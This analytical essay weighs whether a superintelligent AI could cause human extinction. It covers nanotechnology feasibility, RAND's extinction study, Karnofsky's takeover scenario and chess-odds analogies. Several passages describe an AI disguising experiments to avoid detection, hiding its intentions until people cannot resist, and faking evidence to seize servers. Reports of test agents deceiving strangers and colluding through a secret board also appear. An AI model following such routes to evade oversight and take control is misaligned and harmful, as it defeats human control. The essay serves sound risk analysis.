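In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis. Drexler describes the committee's recommendation as favourable in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*. The committee accepted that people could do the theoretical calculations, but it wanted experiments. It wrote that the error rates and speeds the systems Drexler analysed could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", according to a passage reproduced in the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*.

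### Machines made of protein

Cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives algae as an example. They are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a single cell would have about a billion descendants after 30 days if nothing stopped them. Inside cells, a protein called kinesin hauls cargo along a track at up to 200 steps a second, and another protein contains a rotor that turns like a water wheel.

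People can now design proteins that stick to a chosen target, often on the first attempt, but a machine needs parts that move together. In 2022 Alexis Courbet, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington reported designing protein axles and rings that assembled themselves with the axle through the ring. Microscope images showed the parts resting at several different angles, but there was no motor to turn them. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal's 2023 investigation of the plan, describes chemists' successes with other materials, including folded DNA devices that attacked tumours in mice and a molecular arm that picked up another molecule, moved it and released it. To make the arm work, its operators had to change the acidity of the surrounding liquid.

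A factory that takes instructions and builds a different kind of factory is a long way from any of these. A designer could avoid inventing self-copying by modifying a living cell, which already copies itself, but the result would have many of the limitations of living things.

### Machines made of diamond

Yudkowsky's plan calls for machines made of something tougher than protein. Proteins fold into shape under forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare these forces to static cling. They argue that evolution used such weak material because small changes to a protein often leave it working, so evolution could improve proteins gradually. An engineer doesn't need every intermediate version to be useful, which is why people have built things that evolution mostly hasn't, such as wheels and aeroplanes. This is a good reason to expect that machines better than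 cells are possible, but it gives much less indication of how hard they would be to find.

No one has built a self-copying machine out of diamond-like material, and the most serious attempt made little progress. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop Drexler's idea. They planned to build complex structures with many tools at once by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

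Almost all of their published work was theoretical. One study simulated a tip that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, attaches them and withdraws. The atoms attached readily, but when the tip pulled away, tearing them off the surface again took less energy than leaving them there. This was Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, now found in calculations by people who disagreed with him. In simulations, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. Two tips that touched could also fuse together.

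A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal finds this hard to believe, but says he doesn't know enough about that kind of simulation to judge. An AI that had only these papers would face the same conflict. It could run better simulations, but the obvious way to settle the matter is to test the tip physically.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's proposals, agreed to try. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. The microscope moves an extremely sharp tip over the sample. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so each time the tip was damaged, the team had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. They changed to silicon,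 where they managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch by pushing on it.

This is tacit knowledge of the kind that weapon designers relied on, and the theoretical papers contained little warning of it. A superintelligence might have foreseen the trouble with the tips, since the hardness of diamond is well known. It might also have chosen another material from the start.

Researchers have been able to move single atoms since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. Another team moved chosen silicon atoms in 2003 using mechanical force alone. But Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe microscope's tip to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier guesses had been much too optimistic. Yudkowsky,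 for example, wrote in 1999 that he expected the technology by 2010.

Drexler now thinks AI has removed the main obstacle on his original route, protein design. But he also writes that "the chain of required developments remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. So even the idea's inventor does not describe a single mixture in a beaker that quickly leads to everything else. He does expect design to be the slowest part and AI to determine how fast the work goes, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Kelly's.

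### Five things to get right

*Contra EY* had already pointed out that the plan assumes no trial and error. In 2023, in the follow-up to his essay on the falling apple, titotal tried to work out how much the AI would have to predict accurately. He listed five things it would have to model and asked whether it could get each right in the first few tries with almost no experiments.

| What the AI must predict well enough | titotal's guess |
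|---|---|
| People, so that the laboratories don't become suspicious | Easy, though a small risk remains |
| Proteins, so that the first factory works | Unlikely |
| The first factory, so that it can build a second | Not without mistakes, but mistakes here do little harm |
| The second factory, so that it can make a weapon | Probably not |
| The whole planet and every human body, so that nobody survives | Probably not |

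The second step looks hard to him because a factory has to respond to outside signals as well as fold correctly. If the signals are electrical, the AI must predict the proteins' electrical properties, which raises the same difficulties that physicists have with band gaps. The AI would then be relying on one uncertain model built on another.

titotal put the chance that at least one of the five steps cannot be computed in practice at above 99%. He is an expert in only part of this, and he says plainly that his judgements on the separate steps are guesses and impressions. No calculation lies behind the 99%.

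But that guess is consistent with titotal's other guesses. Suppose "easy" means a 95% chance, the forgiving third step has a 90% chance, and each of the other three steps has a 20% chance. The chance that all five work is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.7%. If the other three had a 50% chance each, the result would be about 11%, so a reader moderately more hopeful than titotal about protein machines would reach an answer about 16 times as high.

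### What multiplying leaves out

The arithmetic for a device with many untested parts also applies to a plan with many steps. If a plan depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has a 33% chance. People who find a story like Yudkowsky's convincing often judge each step separately and forget to multiply the probabilities.

Multiplying can also mislead, partly because the steps may not be independent. An AI that understood molecules well enough to design the first factory would probably be good at designing the second. If the three hard steps all depended on the same ability and so succeeded or failed together, the probability would rise from 0.7% to about 17%.

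A critic can also make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Someone in 1961 could have split a Moon landing into fifty steps, given each a generous 95% chance of success, and concluded that the whole project had an 8% chance. But NASA tested the parts and fixed the failures it found, so it didn't need every step to work on the first try.

Retries make the plan much more likely to work. If an AI could try each of the five 80% steps up to three times, each would have a 99.2% chance of eventually working, and the whole plan would have a 96% chance. Even a step with a 20% chance would probably work within 14 attempts. titotal's estimate applies to an AI that gets almost no retries, so it isn't evidence that an AI with a laboratory and several years would fail. The last step, the attack itself, is different because if a first attempt killed half of humanity, the other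 half would know about it before the second.

The estimate also doesn't apply to other plans. titotal says his analysis doesn't rule out an AI taking over the world, and he doubts that a real AI would choose this method. Yudkowsky and Soares say their guess about microscopic machines "isn't critical" to their argument, and the story in their book doesn't rely on any general ability to build things atom by atom. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the story's technologies speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than about how it would do so. That position is reasonable, but it leaves other people without a concrete plan to check.

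### One shot or many

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, argues that an AI could not design a new kind of self-copying machine that worked on the first try. Engineers can get a complicated circuit board right the first time because they build it from tested chips, but nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for microscopic machines. The AI would need good laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The essay argues that people could delay such machines by years if they wanted to, not that the machines are impossible.

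The essay also discusses an AI that uses living cells instead. Cells can already copy themselves, but to replace human industry with them, the AI would have to make them communicate with each other and with its computers, which the essay describes as another huge research project. An AI that wanted only to kill people wouldn't need to do that research.

One respondent argued that this reasoning would have failed badly in 2008. Sceptics then insisted that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and the respondent had considered this prediction the hardest step towards microscopic machines. AlphaFold, which is nothing like a superintelligence, made such predictions in 2020. The respondent had claimed only that an AI could find some special proteins that fold predictably and build with those, which is less than AlphaFold later achieved.

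AlphaFold's success should make sceptics more careful about calling a scientific problem unsolvable. But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, and no similar archive exists for microscopic factories. The reply's point about special proteins is harder to answer, because a designer needs only a few reliable parts.

Another commenter was less sure than Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could design working machines before running any experiments. The commenter would prefer not to bet on it at even odds, but would choose "yes" if forced. The commenter argued that people make so many reasoning mistakes that they have to keep checking against the world. A mind that made far fewer could follow much longer chains of reasoning and combine many weak clues into a firm conclusion. It could also pursue several designs at once, and only one would need to work.

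The same commenter suggested that an AI could build the experiments into the plan. The first mixture might test many variations and keep the ones that worked, without sending results back to the AI. Biologists already do something similar in directed evolution. They make thousands of variants of a protein, keep the best and repeat, but they need a reliable way to pick out the best. The mixture would have to contain that test, and the AI would have to design it correctly the first time.

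The essay argued that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail because the necessary data do not exist. It cited particle physics, as Kelly did, and concluded that somebody would have to measure the particular molecules the machine uses. This is too strong as a general rule, since the 2026 protein designs worked fairly often without anyone measuring those molecules beforehand. It is more convincing for machinery unlike anything in the archives.

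In a long exchange under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal and a reader both thought powerful microscopic machines could be built, but neither defended a plan to do it in a weekend. The reader imagined a million superintelligences with a whole obedient country working for them, and gave them about a 50% chance of producing a very powerful microscopic factory within a few years. He or she put the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at only about 5%. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but he thought that building the laboratories alone could easily take more than a year. The reader admitted to having made up the 50% and suspected titotal of doing the same.

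### Getting caught

titotal argues that experiments matter even if the AI can afford them, because each one takes time and can go wrong, and somebody might notice it. If the proteins failed to form a factory, the AI might need its own laboratory to find out why. It would have to acquire a building, hire staff and invent a cover story. A microscopic factory would speed up the experiments a great deal, but that is no help to an AI that is still trying to build one.

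Suppose each experiment has a chance p of producing what the AI needs and a chance r of exposing it. If both are small, the chance that the AI succeeds before being exposed is roughly p/(p + r). That is about 80% if p is 20% and r is 5%, but only about 17% if p falls to 1% and r stays the same. Better thinking raises p through better designs and lowers r through better cover stories. If a project needs several successes in a row, the AI has to achieve each one before being exposed.

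*AGI Ruin* makes much the same point about people who want to use an AI for some drastic act, such as destroying the world's AI chips. Yudkowsky warns that they would not get a thousand failed tries, "because people will notice". An AI attempting something equally drastic would have the same problem.

The AI could try to pass its experiments off as ordinary research. According to the 2023 essay on nanobots, this might work in the long run, but most of what the AI needs to learn is so specific to microscopic machines that unrelated experiments would not supply it. A cancer drug trial, for example, reveals little about how to build a molecular gear.

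But research on molecular machines is ordinary. Universities and companies do it openly, Drexler wants more of it, and Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Claude designed. An AI could order the first few rounds of parts the same way, and nobody would have a reason to object. It might not need to lie, because it could suggest the experiments to scientists who wanted the results for their own work.

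The later stages would be harder to explain. A device that built copies of itself from air and sunlight would be one of the most famous inventions in history, and a laboratory that made one would want to publish. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts a long period of development with clear warning signs before nanotechnology becomes advanced. It gives, as a rough guess, a 1–2% chance of reaching that point by 2040 without AI that transforms the world.

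Those warning signs are useful only if somebody is looking for them. AISI, whose job is to watch AI systems, took several days to notice that its own test agents were trying to deceive strangers. titotal suggests that people should monitor for experiments an AI would need, using other AIs to help. An AI that needed hundreds of unusual experiments would then be in serious difficulty. Without such monitoring, it might be able to run them one at a time at the laboratory's normal price.

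## Is killing everyone harder than defeating everyone?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, microscopic machines kill every human at the same moment. No army has ever needed to do that, because armies win by killing a small share of the enemy and frightening the rest. An attacker who wanted extinction would have to reach submarine crews, Antarctic research stations and every remote island, and would fail if enough people survived to raise children.

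### The last 820,000 people

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would be far worse than any in history, but it would leave about 820,000 survivors, roughly the population of San Francisco.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

These are shares of everyone alive, so a weapon that killed 99.99% of the people it reached would probably leave many more survivors. If it missed one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would never be exposed, and about 820,000 others would survive exposure. A deadlier weapon would hardly reduce this total of about nine million, because most of the survivors would never have been exposed.

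The survivors would also be harder to kill than the people who had already died. They would tend to be those who lived furthest away, hid soonest or happened to be resistant, and by then they would know something was trying to kill them.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Luisa Rodriguez, in an Effective Altruism Forum post about the collapse of civilisation, puts the genetic minimum lower, at 100 to 1,000 people. Even a smaller group might recover. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

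However, Rodriguez doubts that so few people would feed themselves and survive droughts, storms and disease. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. An attacker might therefore not have to find everybody, but killing 99.99% would probably not be enough. That would leave about 800,000 people, and she expects most of them to live on stored food while they learn to farm or fish. Not knowing how to get food can be fatal, as it was for the more than 100 members of the Franklin Expedition, who died in an Arctic where the Inuit knew how to hunt. But between one and two billion people today already grow their own food as subsistence farmers.

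Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that killed one group would spare others. Suppose 820,000 people live in 820 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸²⁰, or about one in 3,800. If the same people live in 82 groups of 10,000 with the same odds for each group, that chance rises to 44%, although groups that large would be much less likely to face odds that bad.

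Rodriguez warns that calculations like this underestimate the danger if the groups' fates are connected. An AI that hunted survivors would connect them, since it would threaten all the groups at once. To have an even chance of finding all 820 in one search, it would need a 99.92% chance of finding each. Repeated searches would not need to be as thorough. If each search had a 90% chance of finding each remaining group, about 82 groups would be left after the first search and eight after the second. After five, there would be less than a 1% chance that any remained. Real searches would do worse, because a group well hidden the first time would probably be well hidden the next. Even so, an AI that could hunt for years would have a far easier task than one that had to finish in a day.

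### RAND looks for a counterexample

In RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. They left aside whether an AI would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it.

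RAND researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI exploded them over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

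The team also considered whether an AI could cause a nuclear launch. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that they concluded it could not "at present", because of strict safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a role in nuclear decisions, or if an AI broke into the systems. The limit on how many people the warheads could kill would remain unless countries built many more. Other researchers are less reassured. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) describes a Lancet study that treats nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as unlikely extinction threats this century.

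RAND's team took pathogens more seriously. Vermeer writes that people could probably design an attack with nearly 100% lethality, but that communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening. The AI would then need some other way to reach them. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

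Geoengineering came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Speeding up ordinary warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. Somebody would have to produce the gases on the scale of a major world industry and conceal the purpose. The team's clearest route to extinction therefore mainly requires industrial capacity, and great intelligence might be useful mostly for hiding the plan.

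An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single one had to be nearly perfect. And the survivors of an attack might be too few to withstand the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic research, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and says that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. Disasters on that scale are very rare, though, so they would mainly threaten a population that stayed small for thousands of years.

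### What the AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and Vermeer writes that it would fail if it lacked any one of them.

| Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Motive |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Mainly intelligence |
| Access to key physical systems controlled by computers | Physical control |
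| The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers | Physical control |

An AI could use its intelligence to meet the last two requirements, for example by breaking into a chemical plant's computers or hiring people to build robots. But it would not have the plant or the robots until its plan succeeded.

The need to operate without maintainers applies even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Such an AI could let the power stations fail once everyone was dead, but the RAND team expected the stations to fail earlier, while isolated communities were still alive. To hunt those communities down, the AI would need working computers and machines after most of the people who maintained them had died, unless its weapon could kill the remaining survivors without further guidance.

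### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could win control in a similar way and then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

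At Rotterdam's ratio, defeating the whole world would take about a million deaths. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people without making any government surrender, since a virus has no demands and cannot promise to stop. The ratio leaves out most of what made the Dutch surrender. Germany had invaded four days earlier with a large modern army and was threatening to bomb other cities. The Dutch also had reason to think that most of them would live if they gave up. People who knew that surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to stop fighting, so an AI would have to hide its intentions until they could no longer resist.

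After that, the AI would have plenty of time to search repeatedly for hidden groups. It might not have to kill anyone, because if it prevented all births, the last person would probably die within about 120 years. In the comments under the reply, one defender points out that past regimes carried out genocides with simple technology once they controlled a population. A ruler can also make one part of the population kill another.

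This is a good answer to RAND's calculations about survivors. If an AI already had permanent control over everyone, the difficulty of killing them all in one attack would be a poor reason to expect them to survive.

A critic in the same discussion objected that the Observatory had moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. The objection does not answer the challenge to RAND's broader conclusion, since extinction a century after a takeover would still be extinction. But it does show that the Observatory has to explain how an AI could gain power over 8.2 billion people, rather than how it could kill them all at once.

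The Observatory briefly suggests that an AI might manipulate people through the media until they no longer wanted to resist, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. It admits that this is speculative. AI systems have already shown some skill at persuasion and hacking, but changing someone's opinion in a short chat is much easier than winning their lasting obedience. The regimes that committed genocide had soldiers, police and officials from the start, while an AI with an internet connection would have to recruit such people or replace them.

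A superintelligence that controlled computers would not automatically control people. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within months, the Los Angeles Times reports. Such a swarm might cause billions of dollars of damage and kill people by attacking power grids or transport, but the newspaper notes that this might not end humanity, and some experts consider a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched. The danger would grow if more machines were connected. RAND has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI systems bodies.

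*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can reveal how officials might hesitate or disagree, but they cannot establish whether a real AI would win, because the designers decide what the imaginary AI can do.

### Winning by numbers

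Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* explains much more fully how AIs might gain control. He begins with philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence that can manipulate people, make itself rich and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky finds this plausible but thinks the danger does not depend on it. In his own scenario, the AIs are no cleverer than skilled humans and win because there are so many of them.

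Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He thinks they could soon number in the billions.

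People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, so the AIs in his scenario first look for somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property and servers in their own names, or take over a company's servers while faking evidence that they were still doing the company's work. From a secure base they could make money, build robots and develop weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

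Karnofsky answers the objection that there would be warning signs by saying that revolutions have them too. A population can go from peace to open revolt very quickly when people see a chance of winning, and AIs that behaved well until they were strong enough to win would give their opponents little time to react.

Limits on research matter much less to this argument than to Yudkowsky's, because the AIs can win with weapons that people already know how to make. They don't need perfect simulations or designs that work the first time. Kelly's case against thinkism doesn't affect most of this argument.

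Karnofsky's argument is about AIs accumulating resources. His AIs need servers, money, human allies, land and factories, and he describes the danger as AIs coming to "out-number and out-resource" humans. A single copy would be as intelligent as each of the others, but by itself it would be about as dangerous as one talented remote worker. Karnofsky therefore makes a strong case that advanced AI could be dangerous, but he concedes, in effect, that intelligence alone would not be enough.

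He thinks the AIs could start with many of these resources instead of having to gather them all against resistance. Companies would run huge numbers of AIs for profit, and might let them operate vehicles, robots and military equipment. That makes a takeover more plausible, but people could make one less likely by limiting what they hand over.

The argument also depends on the AIs taking the same side. Karnofsky assumes this at the outset, and uses it to answer people who expect rival companies and governments to balance one another. He argues that if the rivals' AIs would all join forces against humans, what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That follows from the assumption, but the comparison would be very different if half of the AIs defended people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated through a secret message board, but they were working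 on the same kind of test for the same company. That is very different from AIs with different owners and instructions uniting against everyone.

AIs could defeat humanity completely without killing everyone. Karnofsky leaves the question of the AIs' goals for other essays.

### Death as a side effect

AIs that had taken control might kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues more generally that AIs might expand industry so far that it killed people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking living things apart for energy and materials. People would then survive only if the AIs cared enough about them to use resources to protect them.

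RAND's team wrote that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. Greenblatt's argument does not contradict this, because it involves an economy enormously larger than today's.

A rough calculation shows how much industry would have to grow for its waste heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If industry ran on nuclear or fusion power and grew until its heat equalled a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, the planet would warm by about 7°C, before counting further effects such as melting ice. That would take 600 times today's energy use, and some people could probably still live near the poles. If industrial heat equalled all the absorbed sunlight, the planet would warm by more than 50°C, and few places,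 if any, would remain habitable.

Reaching that point would take about 6,000 times today's energy use, or between 12 and 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, roughly the rate Binder calculated for a robot economy using existing production methods, that would take more than a decade. Solar power would add much less heat, but the panels might cover farmland. Either way, the AIs would need vast physical resources long before the side effects could kill everyone.

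Whether AIs would let people die depends partly on how much they would give up by keeping them alive. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans might increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or even one in a trillion. An AI with even a slight preference for sparing people might accept a loss that small. The same commenter thought that an AI in a hurry would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally, and put the chance that a takeover would cause billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. These figures are weak evidence because they are guesses about the goals of machines that do not exist.

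Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would die passively while factories spread around them. He expects them to fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once, so he thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the AIs would have to defeat humanity before their industry could grow large enough to kill everyone by accident.

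## Can we set limits on what a smarter opponent might find?

Every obstacle described so far applies to plans people have already thought of. A superintelligence could think of plans nobody has considered. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes finding alternative pathways as "what intelligence is all about". If that is right, our failure to see a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

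In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They couldn't predict its moves in a game against them, because that would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as an AI acting in the world gets smarter, its steps will likewise become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will get what it is after.

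### Moves nobody can list

In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky calls an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner on the board, but the beginner knows it won't knock the board over. How much an agent can surprise us depends on where it is acting. *Strong uncontainability* gives tic-tac-toe as a game in which no mind could surprise us, provided it can't manipulate a real opponent.

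*Rich domain* calls an area of activity rich if it has too many strategies for us to search and the rules we know don't let us easily exclude an outcome. According to *Real is rich*, almost every real problem is rich, even a chess game between two people, because one player might bribe the referee, drug the other player or switch the pieces when nobody is looking. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that we might not recognise a solution even if somebody showed it to us, just as an 11th-century reader might not recognise the blueprint of an air conditioner as a way to cool a room.

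A reader replying to titotal's follow-up essay drew the same lesson from computer security. Even if a cipher is provably secure, an attacker may be able to learn its key by timing the machine that runs it, which takes slightly longer with some keys than others. The proof is correct, but it covers only the attacks its author considered. In the reader's view, a proof that some plan takes too much computing shows only that the AI would have to find a method outside the proof's assumptions.

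Suppose we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable shortcut exists. If the people who have looked would have had a 10% chance of finding such a shortcut, their failure lowers our estimate only to 47%. If they would have had a 90% chance, their failure lowers it to 9%. The argument from unpredictability is a good reason to think their chance was closer to 10%. But it gives no reason to start at 50%, and somebody who started at 1% would stay at about 1%.

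Proponents often base the starting figure on a historical comparison. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their claim that humanity would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But the cavalrymen were presumably about as intelligent as modern soldiers. They would lose because the modern army had two more centuries of experiments and factories behind it. The example of the 11th-century reader has the same problem, since even a perfect understanding of the blueprint would not have produced a compressor or an electricity supply. Both comparisons show that unknown technology can be decisive, but they don't settle the disputed question of whether intelligence could produce such technology without the research and the factories.

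Chess with a handicap is a fairer test, because a program that starts with fewer pieces can make up for them only by playing better.

### An extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superintelligence to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. He saw no point in going into details, because the amateur can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal pointed out that chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving "odds", which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

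Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14 at 3549, which gives him one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game. He then played the program at full strength, with about a second to think per move, and removed some of its pieces.

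Without its queen, Stockfish lost to one player nine times out of ten. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more to get his first win. Missing only a knight, it won every game.

He avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three, and a pawn one. With queen odds, he began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he had 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. He concluded that intelligence can't overcome a large enough imbalance of resources, although he admitted that we can't learn from chess how large it would have to be in a war with an AI.

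Resources also help more when their owner knows how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Humanity's factories and armies would likewise help less if people didn't know how to use them against a superintelligence.

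### Programs that learned to play from behind

Commenters on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong program to test. It picks its moves as if the opponent will always reply perfectly. Being a queen down is hopeless against such an opponent, and Stockfish does not favor moves that set traps a perfect opponent would avoid. One commenter compared Stockfish to an AI that never emails its design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are superintelligent too and would see what the design was for. Several predicted that a program built to exploit human mistakes would do far better.

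Volunteers began adapting Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play with missing pieces. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a version trained for this beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman heavily while playing without one of its knights. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had won only three games and lost ten in three such matches with grandmasters. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) cover larger handicaps and slower games.

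| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
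| Rook | Club players to international masters (1900–2463) | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

These results overturn titotal's figures, which measured how badly Stockfish plays from behind. In March 2025 Kaufman, who runs the Leela programs on his home computers, estimated that a player would need a blitz rating of about 2550 on the website Lichess to break even with Leela at queen odds. titotal's rating was 1200. By the Elo formula, he could expect about one point in 2,400 games, compared with nine in ten when he played Stockfish. The formula is crude for such large gaps, and he would do better in a slow game, but he would still almost certainly lose.

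His broader point still holds, because Leela does lose when the imbalance is large enough. Xiong beat it when it gave up a queen for a knight, although he lost on his first day and had practised against its queen-odds version. Nobody else who took up that challenge, including other grandmasters, won more games than they lost. The imbalance needed to beat Leela is therefore much larger than most people would have guessed in 2023.

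Time to think also helped the humans. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman put the gap at about 600 points, where he would normally expect 500. Leela was playing at blitz speed in Jerusalem, in up to 12 games at once. Even with 90 minutes, players there won only when their moves scored at least 97% for accuracy in Stockfish's analysis. Leela won by keeping the positions complicated until its opponents made errors. The people who beat it simplified into endings they knew how to win, as titotal had done.

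According to the main developer of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, some of its training games let one side search up to eight times as many continuations as the other. The side with more search learned to steer towards positions where its opponent would make mistakes, and the side with less search learned to prefer simple positions. For people worried about a cleverer opponent, this suggests keeping the situation simple, slow and easy to check.

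### Off the board

In chess, both players know all the rules and see all the pieces, but titotal accepts that the real world has secrets, inventions and betrayals, and he thinks these favour the more intelligent side. An AI might also never have to fight at a disadvantage. Several commenters argued that a sensible AI would hide, make allies and gather resources until it was ahead, so a war that it starts with the equivalent of a missing queen assumes it has already made a serious mistake. Speed would also matter more than in chess, where players take turns, because a fast AI would not have to wait for its opponent.

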